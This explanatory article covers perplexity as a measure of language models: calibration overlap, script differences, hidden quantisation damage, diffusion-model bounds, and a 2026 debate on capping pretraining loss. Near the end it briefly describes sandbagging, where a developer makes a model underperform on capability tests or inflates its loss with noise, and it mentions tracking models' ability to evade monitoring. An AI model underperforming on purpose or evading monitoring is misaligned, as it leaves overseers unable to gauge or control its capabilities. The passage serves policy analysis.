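The GPTQ team took their calibration text, 128 segments of 2,048 tokens, from the C4 training set. They also tested on C4 and noted that this result was "not fully zero-shot". A method that adjusts a model's weights to suit C4 could raise perplexity less on C4 than on other text.

The GPTQ paper's own results allow a rough check of whether calibrating on C4 gives an advantage on C4, because simple rounding uses no calibration text. For the smallest OPT model at 4 bits, GPTQ avoided 60% of the loss that rounding had added on WikiText-2, 55% on Penn Treebank and 61% on C4. If the advantage were large, the C4 figure should stand out more. The overlap may matter more for other methods. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, found that SparseGPT's results depended heavily on the number of calibration samples, while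 Wanda's did not. The least fair comparison would test only on WikiText-2, with one method calibrated on WikiText-2 and the other on C4.

Differences between evaluation scripts can be larger than the damage that researchers want to measure. Park, Hyun and colleagues (2024), in *Any-Precision LLM*, tested some of the same OPT models as the GPTQ team, also with 2,048-token windows. These are the two papers' scores for the uncompressed model with 6.7 billion weights:

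| Corpus | GPTQ | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 10.86 | 10.86 |
| Penn Treebank | 15.77 | 12.52 |
| C4 | 12.71 | 13.05 |

Two papers report Penn Treebank perplexities for the same uncompressed model that differ by 3.25. Compressing that model to 4 bits with GPTQ raised its perplexity by only 0.79. A reader who compared the original model's score from one paper with the compressed model's score from the other could conclude that compression had severely damaged the model or greatly improved it.

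The small difference on C4 could come from the choice of pages. On Penn Treebank, one likely cause is the unknown-word marker, `<unk>`. Some tokenisers reserve a special token for it, which rarely appears in training, so the model assigns it almost no probability. Park and colleagues therefore split each marker into its five characters so that the model processes it as ordinary text.

This workaround lowers perplexity both by reducing the total loss and by dividing it by more tokens. Suppose a text has 95 ordinary words of one token each, with an average loss of 2.5, and five markers. If each marker is a special token with a loss of 12, the perplexity is 19.6. If each marker is instead split into five single-character tokens, the loss might be 3 on the opening bracket and 0.02 on each of the other four characters, because the model soon learns what follows the bracket. The perplexity is then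 8.2, but part of that drop comes from dividing by 120 tokens instead of 100. Dividing by the number of words, with each marker counted as one word, would give 12.5.

The marker may not explain the whole difference between the papers, because Park and colleagues say they used the Penn Treebank test set, while the GPTQ team say they used validation sets.

### What a small rise in perplexity can hide

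Jaiswal and colleagues tested compressed versions of Vicuna, a family of open chat models. For each task, they required a compressed model to keep at least 95% of the original's score. Perplexity did not change significantly until pruning had removed 45% to 60% of the weights, but performance on most tasks dropped earlier.

| Task | Weights removed before the score left the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Factual questions, answered from memory | 20–25% |
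| Open-ended chat | about 25% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 20–40% |
| Questions with relevant documents supplied, 7 billion weights | about 40% |
| Questions with relevant documents supplied, 13 billion weights | about 50% |

Pruning thus damaged stored facts well before it damaged the ability to find an answer in a supplied document. Even fairly mild 8-bit quantisation reduced performance on the factual questions by 8% to 10%.

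The study is less clear about how badly perplexity failed, because the team set a numerical tolerance for the tasks but none for perplexity. They called the increases in perplexity marginal compared with those from removing the smallest weights. A stricter limit on perplexity might have caught some of the damage earlier.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured both changes. The table shows the best 4-bit setting they found for each of four models, tested on two sets of questions that the models had to answer from memory.

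| Model | Rise in perplexity | Fall in TriviaQA accuracy | Fall in NQ-Open accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16% | 17% | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6% | 14% | 11% |

Percentages of perplexity and accuracy are on different scales, so this table alone cannot show that perplexity understates the damage. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the rounding error in a more coarsely quantised Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same overall size. Perplexity was almost the same, at 8.84 with the rounding error and 8.94 with the noise. But of the 777 questions that the original model had answered correctly, the model with rounding error got 227 wrong and the one with noise got 506 wrong.

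The lost facts were mostly obscure. At the best settings, the quantised models lost 43% to 51% of the correct answers that none of the other three models gave. Of the correct answers that all three other models also gave, Qwen3-1.7B lost 19% and the rest of the quantised models lost 6% to 9%. Obscure facts seldom come up in ordinary text, so failing to recall them adds little to the average loss.

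Other tests also found that perplexity can miss differences between compressed models. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), models with about the same change in perplexity differed twelvefold in how many rare words they could no longer define. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), WikiText perplexity ranked compression methods correctly for classifying financial text but not for answering questions about numbers. GPTQ had a better perplexity than AWQ, another quantisation method, but did worse on all the numerical questions.

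Compression can also damage a model internally while improving its perplexity. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) cites a study by Duan in which quantising Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits lowered its perplexity but degraded 18.7% of its active features, which are patterns of activity that researchers use to interpret a model. It is unclear how much a user would notice.

### Changes that cancel out

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, explain why perplexity, as an average, can stay the same when a model changes. Suppose a model gives two tokens in a text probabilities of 0.2 each, and its compressed version gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The product is 0.04 in both cases, so both models have a perplexity of 5, although the compressed model would write different text. A low perplexity therefore does not guarantee that a compressed model's probabilities are close to the original's.

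The team plotted the change for each token of WikiText-2 under four quantisation methods, and the changes looked like symmetric noise around zero. They argue that such noise leaves perplexity unchanged, but this is only approximately true. Because a model's probabilities must add up to 1, random noise in the scores it computes them from raises the expected loss. Perplexity therefore usually gets worse, but by less than the size of the individual changes might suggest.

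Accuracy has the same weakness. When Dutta and colleagues ran six quantisation methods on seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On MMLU, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of Llama-2-70B's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. Incorrect answers change more easily because the model's top two choices tend to be closer in probability, and some of the new answers happen to be right.

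Flips were also associated with worse writing in the larger models. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions marked by GPT-4, the same compressed Llama-2-70B scored 7.02 out of 10, down from 7.43. Some smaller models gained slightly, which the team attributed to noise in the marking.

Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting the Kullback–Leibler divergence as well as perplexity, calculated with the original model in place of the true source of the text. Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that actually came next, while the divergence compares the two models' whole distributions at each position, and changes in opposite directions cannot cancel. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the divergence and the share of flipped answers was 0.98. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute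 differences in probability, was roughly equal to the share of flipped answers.

### Why compression researchers still use perplexity

Accuracy is still not a good replacement for perplexity. The GPTQ paper calls perplexity a "very stringent" measure, and its results for OPT-175B support this. At 4 bits, the model's LAMBADA accuracy rose by 1.2 points, which could suggest that compression had improved it, but its perplexity got worse on all three corpora. Similarly, one of Park and colleagues' two 4-bit versions of OPT-6.7B had a higher perplexity than the other on every corpus, but its average accuracy on five tasks was 0.4 points higher.

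Accuracy changes only when a different answer becomes the model's first choice, whereas any change in the probability of the correct token affects perplexity. Accuracy is also noisier, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for a model that answers about half of 1,000 questions correctly. Multiple-choice tests can also hide damage. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pruned models often picked the right answer from a list but could not produce it when asked directly.

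Perplexity can also rank similar methods well. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared 34 pairs of settings for the same model, and in 33 of them the setting that raised perplexity more also made the model lose more answers from memory. A developer can therefore use perplexity to reject broken versions and narrow down the settings, then test the remaining ones on factual questions and the tasks that users care about.

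### Diffusion language models give only a bound

Researchers also use the standard corpora to compare new kinds of language model with the usual left-to-right models. The comparison is difficult for diffusion language models, which start with every position masked and fill in the text over several steps, in almost any order.

Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, introduced one called MDLM. During training, a program hides a random share t of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. BERT learns in a similar way, but always with about the same share hidden. MDLM learns with every share from almost none to all, which makes it possible to compute a limit on its loss for a whole text. With the simplest masking schedule, this is:

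total loss ≤ average over t of (1/t) × Σ −log p(hidden token | visible tokens)

The sum covers only the hidden tokens, so dividing by t makes up for the tokens the model did not have to predict. Researchers estimate the average by hiding tokens at random many times.

The result is a bound because the model can produce the same text in many orders. The text's true probability is its average probability over all those orders, but the formula averages the losses. Suppose a model gives a two-token text a probability of 0.01 if it fills in the first token first and 0.0001 if it fills in the second first. The average probability is 0.00505, which gives a perplexity of 14.1. Averaging the two losses instead gives a perplexity of 31.6. A published diffusion perplexity can therefore be much too high, and comparing it directly with a left-to-right model's exact score puts the diffusion model at a disadvantage.

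A window of 1,024 tokens can be filled in far too many orders to add up. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a fixed rule for which position to fill next, such as the one where the model is most confident. Only one order can then produce a given text, so the researcher replays that order, puts in the true token at each step and adds up the losses.

On held-out web pages, MDLM had a perplexity of at most 22.98 by the usual bound when generating text in random order, and exactly 21.86 when generating it by a fixed rule. A left-to-right model of the same size had a perplexity of 17.54, so the fixed rule removed about a fifth of the gap. But 21.86 is not the exact perplexity of random-order generation, which is still known only to be at most 22.98. *TUBE* (2026) computes a lower bound on perplexity, so the true value lies between that and the usual upper bound.

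### Why Penn Treebank scores are so poor

The table gives upper bounds on the zero-shot perplexities of MDLM and a newer block diffusion model, which processes text in short blocks. Both models were trained on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The MDLM scores come from *Block Diffusion* (2025) and the others from *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026).

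| Test text | MDLM | Block diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 90.96 | 96.27 |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | 64.94 | 61.14 |
| AG News (short news items) | 62.78 | 63.09 |
| LAMBADA | 48.29 | 49.51 |
| PubMed papers | 43.13 | 42.59 |
| arXiv papers | 37.89 | 39.39 |
| WikiText | 33.22 | 30.82 |

Scores for the same kind of model can vary greatly between papers. *Representation-based Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) lists MDLM at 116.30 on LAMBADA, more than twice the figure above. The Gumbel paper also reports a Penn Treebank score of 37.54 for its own method, but describes it as heavily biased because the model received random numbers chosen to match the true text. Papers also report these bounds in different units, according to the survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026).

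Both models in the table score worst on Penn Treebank, mainly because its heavily preprocessed text differs so much from the web pages they were trained on. The same mismatch hurt GPT-2's zero-shot scores. Detokenising is part of the usual procedure for these tests, according to *The Diffusion Duality, Chapter II* (2026), but it undoes only some of the preprocessing.

The bound adds to the problem. By scoring with a fixed rule instead, Turok and colleagues removed 82% of the gap between block diffusion and a left-to-right model on Penn Treebank, but only 31% on WikiText. For MDLM, they removed 34% and 29%. Much of block diffusion's apparent disadvantage on Penn Treebank therefore came from how it was scored.

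The scores are also imprecise. *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 94.86 ± 10.87 on Penn Treebank and 51.83 ± 0.65 on LAMBADA for one version of its model. The paper's Penn Treebank validation text fills only 74 windows of 1,024 tokens, compared with 412 for LAMBADA. The smaller sample alone would make the relative uncertainty about 2.4 times as large as LAMBADA's. It is actually about nine times as large, so the scores must vary for other reasons too.

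In *Dynamic Chunking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a new diffusion model beat MDLM by 3.14 points on Penn Treebank, its largest gain on any of seven corpora. Penn Treebank is so small that a gain of this size is weak evidence of a better model, even though scoring both models on the same text cancels some of the noise.

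## What a lower perplexity says about a model's abilities

Perplexity can show whether compression has damaged a model. When two models are trained separately, it is less clear whether the one with the lower perplexity is also better at answering questions, solving problems and writing code.

There is good reason to expect a link between lower perplexity and greater ability. Text contains facts, calculations and arguments, and a model that has learned the facts and can follow the arguments predicts the text better. For example, a model normally has to have learned the country's capital to give a high probability to the last word of "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar".

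The average loss gives every token the same weight, and few tokens depend on a difficult skill. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the result of a calculation, and a model learns to do the calculation, which raises the probability it assigns to the right result from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.0022. If commas make up 5% of the text, the model could get the same improvement by lowering its loss on commas by 0.044. A small drop in loss can therefore come from a valuable new ability or from slightly better prediction of punctuation.

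### Evidence for a link

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), Xia, Artetxe and colleagues studied versions of Meta's OPT models saved during training. The models range from 125 million to 175 billion weights. They found that perplexity predicted a model's behaviour better than model size did. When a large model partway through training had the same perplexity as a smaller one at the end of training, the two did about equally well on a set of multiple-choice tasks.

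Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, turned the link into a forecast. They related a model's average error on a set of tasks to its loss L:

error ≈ ε − k × exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error of a model that is in effect guessing, and k and γ are fitted to the results of small models. With ε = 0.85, k = 2.1 and γ = 0.75, for example, lowering the loss from 4 to 3 reduces the error from 75% to 63%, and lowering it from 3 to 2 reduces the error to 38%. The same improvement in loss reduces the error more when the loss is already low. The team used such curves to predict the average error of larger models from experiments that needed a twentieth of the computation.

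Both studies compared models trained on the same data. The OPT models share one training collection, and Gadre and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each of their training collections. These results support using loss to track one developer's models while the data stays the same, but are weaker evidence for comparing models from different developers. A forecast of average performance across many tasks can also be accurate even if a model does unexpectedly badly on one of them.

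### Models with the same loss but different abilities

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues compared models trained on simplified datasets, which let them tell when a model had reached the lowest possible loss. Models that had reached it still differed in how well they did on other tasks. The differences came from training for longer after the loss had stopped falling, using a larger model, and using a different training algorithm.

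The team's explanation is that many settings of the weights make the same predictions, but some are better starting points for learning something else. The better ones tended to be "flat", meaning small changes to the weights hardly affected the loss. This experiment shows that models with equal loss can differ in ability, but it doesn't show how large the difference is in practice. Large models trained on real text have not reached the lowest possible loss, and Xia and colleagues found that OPT models with equal perplexity behaved similarly.

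How perplexity relates to task performance also depends on the test text. Magnusson and colleagues found that perplexity on Paloma's sources correlated with results on some tasks and anticorrelated with results on others, so a model with lower perplexity on one source could be worse at a given task. This may be because a training collection with more of one kind of text has less of another.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) studied how much of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2025 came from better data and how much from better models. For each year, they took a public training collection and a published recipe for building and training a model, then trained models with different combinations of collection and recipe. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy sets of questions. This made the results noisier than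 using loss would have, but loss on a fixed test text would have favoured models trained on whichever collection the text most resembled.

Better data reduced the computation needed to reach the same results by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These figures come from small training runs, and the ratio between them might differ for larger ones. But if most of the improvement comes from data, a series of losses on one fixed text measures ability least reliably in the area where developers have made the most progress.

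### How a model can be wrong and still have a low perplexity

A theorem from 2026 shows that averaging can also hide an error. If a compact decoder-only transformer (the usual left-to-right kind) predicts at least one sequence correctly and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly despite a very low perplexity. "Compact" means, roughly, that the numbers representing tokens and their positions stay within fixed limits.

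The reason is that attention takes weighted averages over earlier tokens, so in a long enough text, changing one token hardly alters such a model's predictions. Suppose a model has to copy a string of 1,000 ones and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.999. If a seven replaces one digit in that string and the model's predictions barely change, the model will write 1,000 ones again.

At the position of the seven, the model might give the correct digit a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. The other 999 digits have a loss of 0.001 each. The average loss is 0.0079 and the perplexity is 1.008, which is almost perfect, but the copy is wrong. In a password or a bank account number, that one wrong digit would matter more than the 999 correct ones.

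Real models can often copy a string of this length correctly. The theorem guarantees a failure only for some sequence, which may have to be very long, and it does not establish how often such sequences occur in ordinary use. It also assumes that the model is compact. It is best read as a warning that a low perplexity does not prove an answer is right.

By the same analysis, the more confident of two models must also be sufficiently more accurate, or its perplexity will be worse. Suppose two models choose between two options. The first is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.8, so its perplexity is 1.65. The second is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.98, so its perplexity is 1.83. The second would need to be right about 88% of the time to match the first model's perplexity.

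Selecting by perplexity would reject the second model, even though it is more accurate. That is reasonable if users rely on the probabilities, because the second model is badly overconfident, but it is a mistake if they only want the most likely answer.

### OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

Until November 2026, outsiders could say little about how loss and ability were related in the largest commercial models, because developers rarely published their losses. On 22 November, Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The test text was a held-out set from OpenAI's codebase. Like a standard corpus, it is the same for every model, but nobody outside the company can use it.

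The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7) and 0.91 for GPT-4 (2.5), and has since fallen below 0.8 (less than 2.2). These perplexities are much lower than the usual scores on WikiText-103, mainly because code is easier to predict than prose.

Pachocki proposed using loss, alongside other measurements, to set common limits. Each developer would agree not to go below a certain loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that the proposal did not specify the loss, the milestone or who would check compliance.

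Pachocki argues that tests of particular skills soon become too easy, while loss has remained informative. He also argues that important abilities appeared at certain losses. At GPT-4's level of loss, models began to benefit from reasoning step by step. Below a loss of 0.8, OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls "transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics".

The timing alone does not show that the lower loss caused these abilities, since OpenAI was also improving its other training over the same years. The series would also have been little help in predicting them. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had foreseen which abilities would appear at which loss. This is a serious problem for a limit, which someone has to set before the dangerous ability appears.

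Raschka took a more favourable view and found it fascinating how well loss still tracks the performance users notice. But for a long period, loss did not track this performance in OpenAI's models. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, differed little in loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. From GPT-5.3 onwards, loss fell quickly again.

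### How much faster the loss is falling

The evaluation organisation METR estimated the size of this change in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fits one straight line to OpenAI's losses before February 2026 and another to its losses after. Loss fell by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second, which is 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.07 in the three and a quarter years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it.

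The ratio of 7.1 is uncertain because the first slope is close to zero. If loss had fallen by 0.032 a year in the earlier period instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 4.9. METR puts it at roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

A straight line also describes the earlier period only roughly, since loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but by less than 0.01 from GPT-4 to the reasoning model o3. The second line is based on less than a year of models. Still, even the low end of METR's range is a large change, and the break would be easy to see on a chart.

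### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

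The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures behind this argument. The scores are on AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
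| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

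The matching losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are to be expected, because OpenAI measures the base model, before reinforcement learning. Reasoning models built on much the same base will have much the same loss however capable they become. The table shows that base-model loss leaves out a large part of what makes a model capable, but not that better prediction is useless. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both came before OpenAI combined its largest base models with reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. This fits Gadre and colleagues' curves, although a single pair of models is weak evidence.

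The other two drawbacks would arise if developers adopted a limit. Developers could change the measured loss by adjusting the training mixture or the test format. They would also have a reason to shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves cannot be placed on one scale, because each company measured loss on its own data. Kaplan considers only the shapes comparable, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Even that comparison needs care, because the same improvement in a model can lower the loss more on one text than on another.

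In an update to its November analysis, METR noted that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks the difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

### Why loss and capability sped up at different times

If loss tracked ability closely, a sharp change in one should appear in the other. The research group Epoch AI measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one number. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on ECI and two of three other measures. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

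In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the trend by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. The blogger suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes and that Anthropic adopted it later.

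This timing does not fit OpenAI's loss data. Its capability trend became steeper in 2024, when its loss was almost flat. When its loss began to fall quickly in February 2026, neither ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to work through a problem at length before answering. Getting better at this can raise test scores while base-model loss hardly changes. ECI and METR's index let models use varying amounts of output, so the scores reflect both abilities. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

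Suppose that in 2025 better use of long reasoning added 12 points to a model's score and better pretraining added 3. If they added 4 and 11 points in 2026, the score would rise by 15 points in both years, even though the contribution from pretraining had nearly quadrupled.

The note's explanation is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. One test would be to give every model the same small number of output tokens. If the explanation is right, OpenAI's models should show scores rising faster from early 2026 under that limit. If they don't, other explanations become more plausible, including that OpenAI's loss data overstates how much its base models have improved.

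### Whether the measurement exaggerates the acceleration

Developers now train models on more code, which lowers the loss on a codebase even if the model has not improved at anything else. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised this objection to OpenAI's chart and was also concerned that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement. Raschka, who welcomed the data, likewise thought that some future pretraining gains might come from working out how much code to include.

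In earlier experiments, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained two small models of the same design on different collections of text, and the models' losses on C4 differed by 0.54. By comparison, OpenAI's improvement from GPT-4's loss to 0.8 is 0.11. OpenAI presumably changed its training data much less from one model to the next, but it has not said how much code it trained each model on. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from a better model and how much from training data that more closely matches the test text.

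Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the switch to a tokeniser with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If GPT-4o's tokeniser needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, the fall in loss per token from 0.91 to 0.904 would correspond to a 5.6% reduction in total loss.

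A correction would then make the period before 2026 look less flat and the later acceleration less sharp. It could remove the acceleration only if OpenAI had changed its tokeniser again in 2026 to one that produced more tokens. Publishing bits per byte would settle the question.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Much of the random variation cancels out because all 13 models predicted the same text. But a small set may happen to contain a style of code, or a few software libraries, that became more common in the training data. An improvement on those could look like an improvement in predicting code generally. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact but does not rule it out.

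### Ivanov's study of open-weight models

Anyone can measure the loss of a model whose weights are public. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used such measurements to estimate how much more capable models become over time at the same base-model perplexity. The study covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the available machine.

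For each model, Ivanov took the ECI score of the finished version and measured the loss of its base model, adjusted so that the tokeniser made no difference. The next step was to fit a formula of this form:

ECI score ≈ a − b × loss + c × release date

The term b × loss accounts for better prediction, and c × release date accounts for everything else that improved over time. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. Two models with the same loss but released a year apart differed by an estimated 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

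Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%).

The study is also relevant to the objection about code. Ivanov measured loss on three mixtures of text, all newer than the models' training data: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. The losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, and the 52% figure hardly changed between them. Losses on single datasets were less strongly correlated, which is a reason to use several.

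This supports using code as a test text for comparing many models. It does not rule out Ord's concern about OpenAI's chart, because a single company could still have increased its share of code in early 2026. Testing that would also require OpenAI's losses on ordinary prose.

The 52% is approximate for other reasons too. The analysis covers only nineteen models, and models from the same laboratory are not independent of each other. When Ivanov repeated it with models from only one laboratory, the estimate moved more, though it stayed within the margin of error. The release date also captures anything that raised scores over time, such as training aimed at the tests in the index, so some of the 6.9 points may not be an improvement that users would notice.

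### Loss as the basis for a limit

Ivanov's result suggests that a limit on base-model perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave like open-weight ones. Over two years, the best open-weight models would gain about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov does not think this makes the proposal bad, because halving the speed may be better than setting no limit, and may even be the right amount of slowing.

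The actual effect could well be smaller. All 19 models were developed without a limit, when developers could choose freely between improving pretraining and improving reinforcement learning. Under a limit, they would move money and researchers from pretraining to whatever remained unrestricted, and capability at a fixed perplexity would probably rise faster than 6.9 points a year. Ivanov also warns of this.

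Lorica notes that developers could also use the time to find better training methods. Loss might then drop suddenly instead of gradually once they met the agreed milestone and the limit moved, which would defeat part of the purpose.

A limit would also reverse the usual incentive to cheat. On an ordinary benchmark, developers benefit from a score that is too good, and the main concern is test text in the training data. Under a limit, they would benefit from a loss that makes the model look worse than it is. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could still be extremely capable even though its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter.

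A developer could do this less obviously by mixing the model's predictions with random guessing, giving 90% of the weight to the model and 10% to a uniform choice over the vocabulary. The order of the model's preferred tokens stays the same, and anyone who knows how the predictions were mixed can undo it. But the loss rises by up to 0.105, so a model with a true loss of 0.75 could appear to have a loss of about 0.85. That difference equals eight months of progress at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026. An inspector with access to the weights and the code could find this, but a reader could not detect it from the company's published number.

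Limits on computing power, the more familiar proposal, are also flawed because they miss improvements in training efficiency. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, who thinks perplexity is much better than computing power alone because much of the progress comes from using the same computing power more efficiently. A model trained more efficiently has a lower loss for the same computing power, so a limit on loss would count that progress.

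Kaplan instead proposes tracking several measures together. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to follow overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others and work with outside evaluators. These measures would cover reinforcement learning, which base-model loss leaves out. But a developer could make a model underperform on capability tests too, and such tests become too easy within a few years, which is why Pachocki preferred loss. It makes sense to use both kinds of measure because they have different weaknesses. Neither company has proposed relying on loss alone.

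### What a shared test text would add

Mowshowitz asked all the leading companies to publish their perplexities, ideally in a form that allows comparison between models. A separate curve for each company is enough to show whether its pretraining is speeding up. However, separate curves can't be used to set one numerical limit for all companies, because a loss of 0.8 on OpenAI's code may be easier or harder to reach than 0.8 on Anthropic's.

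If every company used the same test text, reported bits per byte, and followed the same rules for windows and document boundaries, a difference between two scores would no longer come from the text, the unit or the evaluation script. The text should include prose and code from many sources, with a separate score for each, so that an improvement on code alone is easy to tell apart from a general one.

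C4 and WikiText-103 are already shared texts, but copies of both are all over the web and in companies' training data. A new public corpus would have the same problem within months. The obvious alternative is escrow, where an independent body writes or collects the text, keeps it secret and publishes only the scores.

Escrow is difficult in practice because either the companies must give the evaluator their base models, which are among their most valuable secrets, or the evaluator must run the text on the companies' computers, where someone could copy it. Evaluators could limit the harm from copying by using each batch of text only once. As with other tests on fresh text, they would then need to score a fixed reference model on every batch. An open-weight model would be convenient for this because anyone can keep running it.

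The evaluator would also need access to the base model and some way to confirm that the company's products were built from it. Public access to a chatbot would not be enough, because reinforcement learning and other later training change a model's probabilities, so a score from the finished product would mean something different.

Even if the shared text were kept perfectly secret, the company whose training data most resembled it would have an advantage. Taking the text from many sources would reduce that advantage but not remove it. Loss on the shared text would also still not measure the effects of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 would have almost the same loss on any corpus, despite their very different abilities.
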